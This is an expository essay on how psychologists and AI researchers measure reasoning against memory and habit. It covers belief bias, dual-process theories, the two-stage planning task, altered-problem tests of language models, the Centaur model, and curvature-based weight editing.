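People sometimes work an answer out and sometimes give the one that comes to mind. Measuring how much of each a person does would give psychologists a human score to compare with a language model's. Without one, the claim that people reason and models don't has no fixed human baseline. The most developed attempts at this measurement contrast logic with belief, or planning with habit.

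### Logic against belief

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with arguments of four kinds:

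| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | No highly trained dogs are vicious. Some police dogs are vicious. So some police dogs are not highly trained. |
| Invalid | No highly trained dogs are vicious. Some police dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some police dogs are not highly trained. |

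The two arguments in each column have the same conclusion, so only the premises can explain why people accept one more often than the other. One argument in the left column is invalid because its premises allow every highly trained dog to be a police dog.

Evans and colleagues told students to assume the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion followed. Two indices summarise the students' acceptance rates. The logic index is the average acceptance rate for valid arguments minus that for invalid ones. The belief index is the average acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus that for unbelievable ones.

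| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| Logic index | 19 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Belief index | 65 | 38.5 | 49.5 |

In Experiment 1, the logic index is (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19. A perfect logician would score 100 on logic and 0 on belief, and someone who judged only whether the conclusion was believable would score the reverse. Belief had more than three times the effect of logic in the first experiment but only slightly more in the second, although the tasks were very similar. With 24 participants, one answer changes a rate by about four points, so some of the difference may be chance. The instructions for Experiment 3 stressed logical necessity more, yet the belief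 index was still close to 50.

The indices also depend on how believable or unbelievable the conclusions are. When other students rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale, the believable ones were rated near the top, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about one point below the middle. More absurd conclusions would probably have raised the belief index, even with the same participants.

The two indices also always add up to the first acceptance rate in the table minus the fourth, so together they can't exceed 100. If someone's indices add up to 100, one can rise only if the other falls, regardless of how she thinks.

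Even a high logic index doesn't show that someone is following the logic. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, used pairs of arguments like these:

- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared.
- If the tumour grows, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared.

Neither argument is valid, but people tend to accept the first and reject the second, apparently because the parts of the first match. In one experiment, participants judging validity accepted matching arguments more often than non-matching ones, by 97 percentage points when the matching arguments were valid and by 93 when they were not. These participants would have looked like excellent logicians on a test that included only the cases where the matching arguments were valid. After a short course in logic,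 the 93-point gap fell to 21. Evans and colleagues had ruled out one such surface cue in their third experiment by rearranging the premises, but no experiment can rule out every cue.

A high belief index doesn't show that someone is ignoring the logic. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that the contrast between logic and belief is unnecessary if logic is extended to uncertain statements. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the combined doubt about the premises. Someone who gives the conclusion a 10% chance must therefore have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 90%, which is a good reason to distrust the argument. The instructions asked participants to set such doubts aside, which is unusual outside a logic class.

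Evans and colleagues also recorded some participants as they thought aloud. People often misreport their own reasons, but what these participants mentioned, and in what order, predicted their answers. Of those who mentioned the premises and then the conclusion, 30% rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, compared with 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion. But 54% of the premises-first group accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Participants also didn't divide simply into logical and illogical people. In Experiment 3, each participant judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

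Language models also show belief bias, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, so the bias alone doesn't distinguish them from people.

### One dimension or two

Dual-process theories explain belief bias as a conflict between two types of thinking. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which fast, automatic Type 1 processes supply a default answer and slower Type 2 processes may override it. Type 2 processes depend on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Much of the evidence comes from conditions that affect one kind of judgement more than another. Under time pressure, for example, belief affects people's answers more and logic affects them less.

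Single-process theories hold that people assess every argument in the same way. On one such account, a person accepts an argument if its strength for her is above a threshold. She may use a higher threshold when asked whether the conclusion must be true than when asked whether it is plausible.

Differences in threshold alone can look like evidence of two processes. Suppose a valid argument has an average strength of 2 and an invalid one an average of 0. Strength varies between occasions, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for calling an argument "plausible" is −0.5, and the threshold for calling it "valid" is 1.

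| | Judged plausible | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 99% | 84% |
| Invalid argument | 69% | 16% |
| Difference | 30 points | 68 points |

The arguments differ only in strength. The gap between them is smaller in the first column because acceptance of the valid argument can't go above 100%. This makes validity seem to matter more than twice as much when people judge validity, as if a separate logical process had taken over.

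A reversal would be stronger evidence against a single dimension. If people call argument A valid more often than argument B, but call B plausible more often than A, a single scale of strength can't produce both results, because changing the threshold raises or lowers acceptance of both arguments without reversing their order.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, turned single-process and dual-process theories into a large set of models of this kind. They used signed difference analysis to work out which patterns of increases and decreases each model rules out. This method assumes only that acceptance never falls as the underlying quantity rises, and doesn't require equal steps in one to produce equal steps in the other. They then checked the models against an earlier experiment, a database of similar studies and a new experiment, in which people judged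 valid and invalid arguments for validity or plausibility.

The only testable model that could account for all three data sets had a single dimension of argument strength and separate thresholds for the two judgements. All the testable two-dimensional models failed. They could fail where a simpler model succeeded because the models also differed in how freely the thresholds could move. A two-dimensional model with enough freedom would fit any result, so no experiment of this kind could reject it. For one type of argument in the new experiment, a conventional analysis in Stephens and colleagues' supplement did find that validity affected the two judgements differently, which is the sort of result that researchers had often taken as a sign of two processes.

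Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied a related test to evidence that Evans and Stanovich had cited. In the time-pressure experiment, ranking the kinds of syllogism by how often people accepted them gave nearly the same order with and without time pressure. The small differences were not enough to rule out a single dimension. The team ran 16 tests on results from nine papers. Most of the papers did not report how much participants varied, so the team assumed a figure. Six tests indicated more than one dimension when the assumed variation was small, but none did at larger and probably more realistic values. However, a test may fail to detect a second dimension because it has too little data.

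The number of dimensions can also differ from the number of processes. Suppose one process checks the logic, another compares the conclusion with memory, and the person adds the two results before making any judgement. The test would find one dimension, despite the two processes. This is still a problem for measuring reasoning, because the judgements reflect only the total.

Ghasemi and colleagues later found a case where one dimension isn't enough. Their participants judged either whether an argument was valid or whether its conclusion was believable, before and after the course in logic. The course changed the validity judgements much more than the believability ones, and the team rejected a single underlying variable in an exploratory analysis. However, "Is this conclusion believable?" is further from "Is this argument valid?" than "Is this argument plausible?" is, because it is only about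 the conclusion. The number of dimensions researchers find therefore depends partly on which questions they compare.

### Can the dispute be settled?

Single-process theories of thinking hold that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree, while dual-process theories hold that they differ in kind. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), the psychologist Wim De Neys argued that no good evidence favours either side. Both sides can accept, for example, a finding that deliberate answers are slower and need more working memory. De Neys added that settling the matter would be irrelevant to psychologists, because knowing that two things differ in kind does not explain how either works.

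In a commentary, the philosopher Aliya Dewey replied that the question matters if it is about whether thinking uses one type of algorithm or two. She compared it to asking whether two pathways in the visual system do the same type of processing. De Neys (2021) criticised this proposal in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*. Dewey's version is still more useful for the comparison with language models, because whether a system reasons also depends on its procedure.

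De Neys later developed his own dual-process theory in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023), in which intuition can produce logical answers. If so, a quick correct answer no longer counts against the theory, and speed is a poor guide to which process produced the answer. Sherman and Klein (2023) objected that such adjustments make the theory more complicated and harder to refute. They would rather test separately whether a given process is fast, automatic or dependent on working memory. This would give several measurements instead of the single one implied by the usual distinction between intuition and reasoning.

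### Planning and habit

Researchers who study reward learning come closer to what Dewey asked for, because they write both procedures as formulas. A model-free chooser repeats whatever was rewarded before, while a model-based chooser works out where each option is likely to lead and how good that outcome would be. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that can distinguish the two in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011).

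The participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and choosing one of these may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly over about 200 trials, so the participant has to keep learning.

Suppose she chooses A, lands on the blue screen, which is unusual for A, and wins. On the next trial, the two procedures favour different choices:

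1. The model-free procedure raises the value of A, because choosing A led to a win. It favours A again.
2. The model-based procedure raises the value of the winning symbol on the blue screen. Since B is the more likely way to reach that screen, it favours B.

If A had led to the pink screen and she had won there, both procedures would have favoured A. The unusual transitions are therefore the most useful for telling the two procedures apart.

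Daw and colleagues combined the two values with a weight *w*:

value = *w* × model-based value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

A *w* of 0 means purely model-free choice, and a *w* of 1 means purely model-based choice. In the example, suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the win raises both the model-free value of A and the value of the winning blue symbol to 0.75. The model-based value of A is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

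| Chooser | Value of A | Value of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (*w* = 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.39) | 0.68 | 0.57 | A |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.8) | 0.61 | 0.64 | B |
| Model-based (*w* = 1) | 0.575 | 0.675 | B |

The median *w* among Daw's 17 participants was 0.39, so the typical participant seemed to mix the two procedures. The figure doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of trials. In the example, the preference switches from A to B at a *w* of about 0.71, because the uncertain transitions bring the two model-based values close together.

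*w* appears to suit the comparison between people and models. "Blue is good, B usually leads to blue, so choose B" is a short piece of reasoning under the definition used here, while repeating A requires no intermediate step. Both procedures aim to win money, so *w* distinguishes between procedures even when the objective is the same. It also differs from accuracy, since Wouter Kool and colleagues showed in 2016 that model-based choice earned almost no extra money in the original task. A low *w* may therefore mean that someone saw little point in planning, even if she could have planned well.

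The trouble is that nobody observes *w* directly. Researchers estimate it together with six other quantities, such as how fast a person learns and how much she tends to repeat her last choice. The estimate also assumes that she uses some mixture of these two procedures and no other. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that this assumption can make a habit look like planning. Consider someone who has learned four fixed responses:

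- After a win on the blue screen, choose B.
- After a loss on the blue screen, choose A.
- After a win on the pink screen, choose A.
- After a loss on the pink screen, choose B.

In the example, she switches to B as a planner would, but she only uses a four-entry table to look up a response to the last outcome. Long practice could produce this table without any planning on each trial.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found the opposite error in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They gave participants much more detailed instructions, including a story that explained each event in the task. In one version, the symbols stood for magic carpets that flew to one of two mountains, and the wind sometimes blew a carpet to the wrong one. People given these instructions made mainly model-based choices and showed little or no sign of using the simple model-free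 procedure.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated participants who always planned but misunderstood the task. One treated a first-stage symbol as unlucky in itself, even though the symbol affected only which screen came next. The standard analysis classified these simulated participants as acting partly from planning and partly from habit. The researchers also found signs that many real participants misunderstood the task in important ways. A *w* of 0.39 could therefore come from someone who mixes planning with habit, or from someone who always plans but misunderstands the task.

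The instructions given to people would greatly affect how a language model compares with them. If a model did the task and got a *w* of 0.7, it would appear to plan more than Daw's participants did, but it might appear to plan less than people who had heard the story about the carpets.

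## Experiments that alter familiar problems

Changing a number in the question exposed the student who had copied from the answer key. Researchers do much the same with language models, and sometimes with people. They keep the steps that a problem requires, change how familiar it looks, and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of reliance on familiarity:

gap = accuracy on the familiar version − accuracy on the altered version

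Experimenters can calculate the gap from right and wrong answers alone, so it is easier to obtain than Højer's shift, which compares probabilities. For the same reason, they can measure it in people. But the gap is a fair measure only if the altered problem is no harder in other ways.

### Common and uncommon answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues made a prediction based on how language models are trained. Because models learn to predict text that people have written, they should do better when the right answer is a probable string of words, even if probability has nothing to do with the task. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps for every message, but GPT-4 did much better when the decoded message was probable.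 McCoy's team also expected the probability of the question's wording to matter, but less than the answer's.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the test on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The tasks were shift ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles such as "the" with a neighbouring word, and reversing a sequence of words. o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable. It also wrote more tokens before reaching an improbable answer, a rough equivalent of longer reaction times in people.

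The effect shows that something irrelevant to the task influences the answer, but it doesn't show that the model skips the decoding. Someone who decodes a message by hand and gets "the cat sat on tie mat" will probably correct "tie" to "the". She would therefore make fewer mistakes on sentences than on random words, even though she decoded every letter.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on the same altered problems. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick.

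| Riddle | Trick-free version |
|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How? (His horse's name is Friday.) | He leaves on Monday. How? (Monday is three days after Friday.) |
| Six people each take one of six eggs, yet one egg is still in the basket. How? (The last person took the basket too.) | Five people each take one. How? (Six minus five is one.) |
| Which is largest: circle, square or triangle? (Triangle has the most letters.) | Which is largest: a tiny triangle, a medium circle or a large rectangle? (The rectangle.) |

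Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each, three of each kind. Another language model marked the models' answers, and a person checked a sample of 240.

| | Riddles | Trick-free versions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

On an ordinary test that mixed the two kinds, models and people would have scored almost equally. These scores count any logically valid answer as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one intended answer per question. Under that rule the people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the contrast between models and people remained.

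The models and people also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the models' errors on the trick-free versions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. People's most common mistake on the real riddles was taking them literally, but this made up only 57.6% of their errors.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows four of the nine models.

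| Model | Riddles | Trick-free versions | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the riddle and the less likely it was to solve the trick-free version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for riddles and by 0.76 for trick-free versions. A 50% chance of a right answer would therefore rise to 59% for a riddle and fall to 43% for a trick-free version. This is good evidence that memory of the original riddle interfered with solving the trick-free version.

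Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 51 points higher on the trick-free versions. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models don't evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick. That seems too strong even for the average model, since the models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to riddles and 49.7% of those to trick-free versions. For people, the rate fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

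The conditions also favoured the people. No model ran with extended reasoning, and the prompt called for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The people had paper and no time limit. The results are therefore weak evidence of what these models can do when they write out intermediate steps first.

The groups also differed in their familiarity with the riddles. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had evidently memorised. A fairer comparison would test people who know the original riddles by heart, and they might well make mistakes too. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

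Nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so expecting one is sensible. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this doesn't excuse failing to check whether the trick is needed. But the question "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, and a reader who recognises the riddle may suspect a misprint. An experimenter could separate these explanations by warning both groups that some questions are straightforward.

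### Real and invented facts

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. The researchers made ten versions of every text by replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, following rules that kept the logic intact. For example, if a text mentions 14 casualties (9 injured and 5 dead), the new version might have 17 (11 and 6), because the parts must still add up to the total. An AI system drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes.

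Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, working with dates, or another kind of inference. A model could answer many of the original questions from memory, but not the invented versions. The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 |
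| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 1.09 |

The error ratio is the error rate on invented facts divided by the error rate on real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, got 4.33% of the real questions wrong and 7.70% of the invented ones. The accuracy gap is 95.67 − 92.30 = 3.37 points, and the error ratio is 7.70 / 4.33 = 1.78.

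Llama 3.1 8B has a much smaller gap, but that doesn't make it the better reasoner. Part of the difference arises because Llama had fewer right answers to lose, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap at all. If Llama had lost the same share of its right answers as Claude did, about 3.5%, its gap would have been 2.8 points, which is still twice the actual figure. The rest of the difference comes from averaging over different kinds of question. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented facts, Llama lost 6.6 points and Claude lost 7.8, but Llama's score rose slightly on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same.

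The error ratio has the opposite fault. If a model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.7%, the ratio would be 3, though the model had got only two more answers in a thousand wrong. Tighidet and colleagues therefore recommend reading both figures alongside accuracy on the invented facts.

They also tested whether a chain of thought closes the gap, which the riddle study left open. OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes one, scored 15 points higher than OLMo 3 7B Instruct on reasoning questions with real facts and 12.6 points higher on those with invented facts, so the gap was larger with a chain of thought. GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning effort can be adjusted, had a gap of 3.10 points at low effort and about 4.35 at medium and high. The differences between these gaps were too small to rule out chance, but more effort clearly didn't remove the gap.

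The models rarely answered with the real fact. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of a model's wrong answers matched the original answer. Familiarity must therefore have helped in some other way.

A further experiment replaced only some of the facts with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose to about half, then partly recovered. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. The dip suggests that mixed texts cause an extra difficulty, because what the model has learned about the remaining real names conflicts with the text.

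Such conflicts should mostly disappear when every name is invented, but a gap remains, perhaps because strange names are harder to keep apart. People may have the same trouble, so without human scores on the same texts, the gap can't show that models and people differ.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) kept the rules of puzzles fixed and made the puzzles longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

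The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without it did as well or better. Extended reasoning helped with medium puzzles, but on the hardest ones both versions scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

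A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the tests failed to separate the models' ability to reason from their ability to write out long answers. It objected that some solutions were too long for the models to give in full, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The second objection is right about River Crossing, because a boat that holds three can't bring six or more pairs across.

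The output limit explains less of the failure, because the models began to fail at eight discs. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution with eight discs needs only about 2,600 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. A solution with 13 discs would exceed the limit, at about 82,000 tokens.

Small slips could explain that failure. Suppose a model knows the method but gets each move wrong with a fixed probability. The chance of writing a whole solution without a mistake is then:

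| Discs | Moves | 1% chance of a slip per move | 0.1% chance of a slip per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Accuracy can therefore collapse even though the procedure stays the same. A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake somewhere too. Mistakes in carrying out the method would also explain why supplying it made no difference, since the method is widely known and knowing it doesn't prevent them.

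The length of the solution doesn't explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In River Crossing, its solutions were valid only up to about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rarer on the web. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess. River Crossing also allows more choices at each step.

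The paper tested models from the first half of 2025 and suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 count against such a barrier, because those games also require long sequences of moves.

### Believable and unbelievable arguments

An experimenter can also keep an argument's logic the same and change whether its conclusion is believable. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues did this in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, testing models and people on syllogisms, simpler inferences and the card-based selection task. Both groups generally did better when the content agreed with the logic than when the two conflicted. Models also tended to be less confident on questions that people took longer to answer.

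People show the same bias, so the bias can't prove that models don't reason. But models learned from text that people wrote, so they might reproduce human mistakes without sharing the process that causes them. The resemblance is also only partial, since the larger models did much better than the people on the selection task and made different errors.

### A model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model, to imitate people. They used written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The training loss counted only the tokens that recorded a choice, so Centaur was trained to predict which option a person would pick.

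For people whose records were left out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56 for the choice the person made.

Centaur also predicted people's choices in the magic-carpet version of the two-stage task, though it had trained only on a spaceship version. Its loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a model that combined planning and habit. When Centaur performed the two-stage task itself, some runs looked like planning, some like habit and others like a mixture, much as with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses this spread as the human error profile for the task. But a system could reproduce the spread by copying planners' choices, without working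 out where any option leads.

The evidence is weaker for logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data. On questions based on a law school admission test, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. Questions in that test normally have five options. If these did too, giving each option an equal probability would have produced a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

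Critics asked whether Centaur used the description of the task at all. Xie and Zhu reported, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that it still predicted choices well after they had removed crucial information from the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They compared its loss with that of the psychologists' models under three conditions:

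- With the instructions removed but the record of the experiment kept, Centaur was better on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order always to output "J", it was again better on all four.
- With everything removed except the choices themselves, it was better on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. The last condition supports this conclusion best, because a bare list of choices contains no task to understand. People's habit of repeating their choices can be enough to predict them well. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, for example, a program that uses only this fact would have an average loss of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin.

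The other two conditions are less convincing. In one of the experiments, the record mentions how many points each choice earned and how many the other would have earned, from which a reader could work out the task. The order to output "J" also conflicts with what Centaur learned to do. If the record shows that a participant has often pressed another key, someone trying to predict her next choice should ignore the order too. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the order as "Please choose option A" and Centaur's answers as correct, but the test scored predictions of what people had chosen.)

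Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions, so it made some use of them, or at least benefited from their resemblance to its training data. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that results from four tasks don't refute the wider project but do shift the burden of proof.

Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Musslick (2025) considers Centaur a significant step towards predicting behaviour, but not yet a dependable substitute for participants or an accurate model of cognition. Musslick adds that a simulator needn't explain the mechanism, giving the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. Even Centaur's behaviour isn't consistently humanlike.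 According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

Centaur predicts planners' choices better than a formula that contains planning does, so a close match with human behaviour is poor evidence that a model follows the same procedure as people.

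### Problems nobody has solved

An altered riddle still resembles a riddle in the training data. Unsolved problems test novelty more strictly, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has written down.

Someone has to check that the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that he had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which was useful, but as a literature search.

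Announcements of this kind also leave out the failures. If a laboratory tries thousands of problems and publishes only the few it solves, readers can't work out the success rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, included the failures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), and reported a success rate of 2 in 68, or about 3%, with a fixed budget.

Successes on unsolved problems are more informative than failures, so a score of 3% doesn't suggest the near-total lack of understanding that it would on a school test. Failure on the other 66 is weak evidence against reasoning, since every mathematician who had tried them had failed too. A comparison with people would need mathematicians to work on the same problems with a comparable budget, and most of those mathematicians would probably solve none.

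Researchers can't fully tell from a new solution how the model found it. The model may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do, and a combination in which each step supports the next is reasoning under the definition used here. It may also have produced thousands of failed proofs before one passed a check. The finished proof would look the same either way, so researchers would also need the record of the attempts.

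### Different procedures, same gap

The size of a gap doesn't reveal how much a system relies on memory. Consider four invented systems that answer familiar problems and altered versions of them:

| System | Familiar | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls every familiar answer and repeats it when the problem changes | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Recalls half of the familiar answers; works out everything else with 90% accuracy | 95% | 90% | 5 |
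| Recalls nothing; works everything out but slips more often with strange names | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Recalls every familiar answer; works out the altered problems perfectly | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second and third systems have the same gap, though one recalls half of its familiar answers and the other recalls none. The fourth has no gap, although it never works out a familiar problem. It resembles a person who knows her multiplication tables and can also do long multiplication, and who can clearly reason about numbers.

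Wrong answers can be more informative than the gap. The first system repeats the old answer, which is why Tighidet and colleagues counted such repetitions. Looking for a trick in a trick-free riddle is weaker evidence of recall, because a model might invent a new trick. To distinguish the second system from the third, an experimenter could test recall separately, as Fascendini and colleagues did with the openings of riddles, and check whether the system does better on the problems it remembers, as only the second would. That difference would show only that memory helped, not whether the system recalled the whole answer or just one step of the working.

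## Evidence from inside models and brains

Researchers can study how an open model produces its answers as well as whether they are right. They can remove some of its parameters, estimate which training texts influenced an answer, or replace an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes. To study people, they rely mostly on brain scans, brain injuries and timing.

### Sorting weights by curvature

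Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Once training has brought the loss near a minimum, moving a weight in either direction raises the loss. Curvature measures how sharply:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

A change of 0.5 raises the loss by 1 where the curvature is 8, but only by 0.01 where it is 0.08.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, because small changes to certain weights can ruin a model's recall of a memorised text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) that averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. For example, if a part of the weights helps with all of 1,000 texts and has a curvature of 2 on each, its average curvature is 2. A part used only to recite one text may have a curvature of 100 on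 that text and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.1. Ranking the parts by average curvature therefore puts those shared across texts at the top and those used for single texts near the bottom.

The researchers, who work at the AI company Goodfire, sorted the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At each weight matrix (a grid of weights), record the incoming signals and how the loss would respond to small changes in the output.
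2. Find the main directions of the incoming signals and of the loss responses, and give each direction a strength.
3. Pair every input direction with every output direction. Each pair is one component of the matrix, and the product of its two strengths estimates its average curvature.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

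If the input strengths are 4 and 1 and the output strengths are 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. They add up to 20, so the first component makes up 60% of the total, and the other three are dropped.

Merullo and colleagues edited matrices in three of the model's 32 layers. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4% of them. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. General prediction got slightly worse, by about 0.26 bits per token. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

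| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

The method also worked on a clear case of memorisation. The team trained an image classifier on pictures, 10% of which had random labels. The classifier gave the false label to 81.6% of the mislabelled pictures before a similar edit and to 3.5% afterwards. After the edit, it gave the true label to 66.5% of them, although it had never been trained on those labels.

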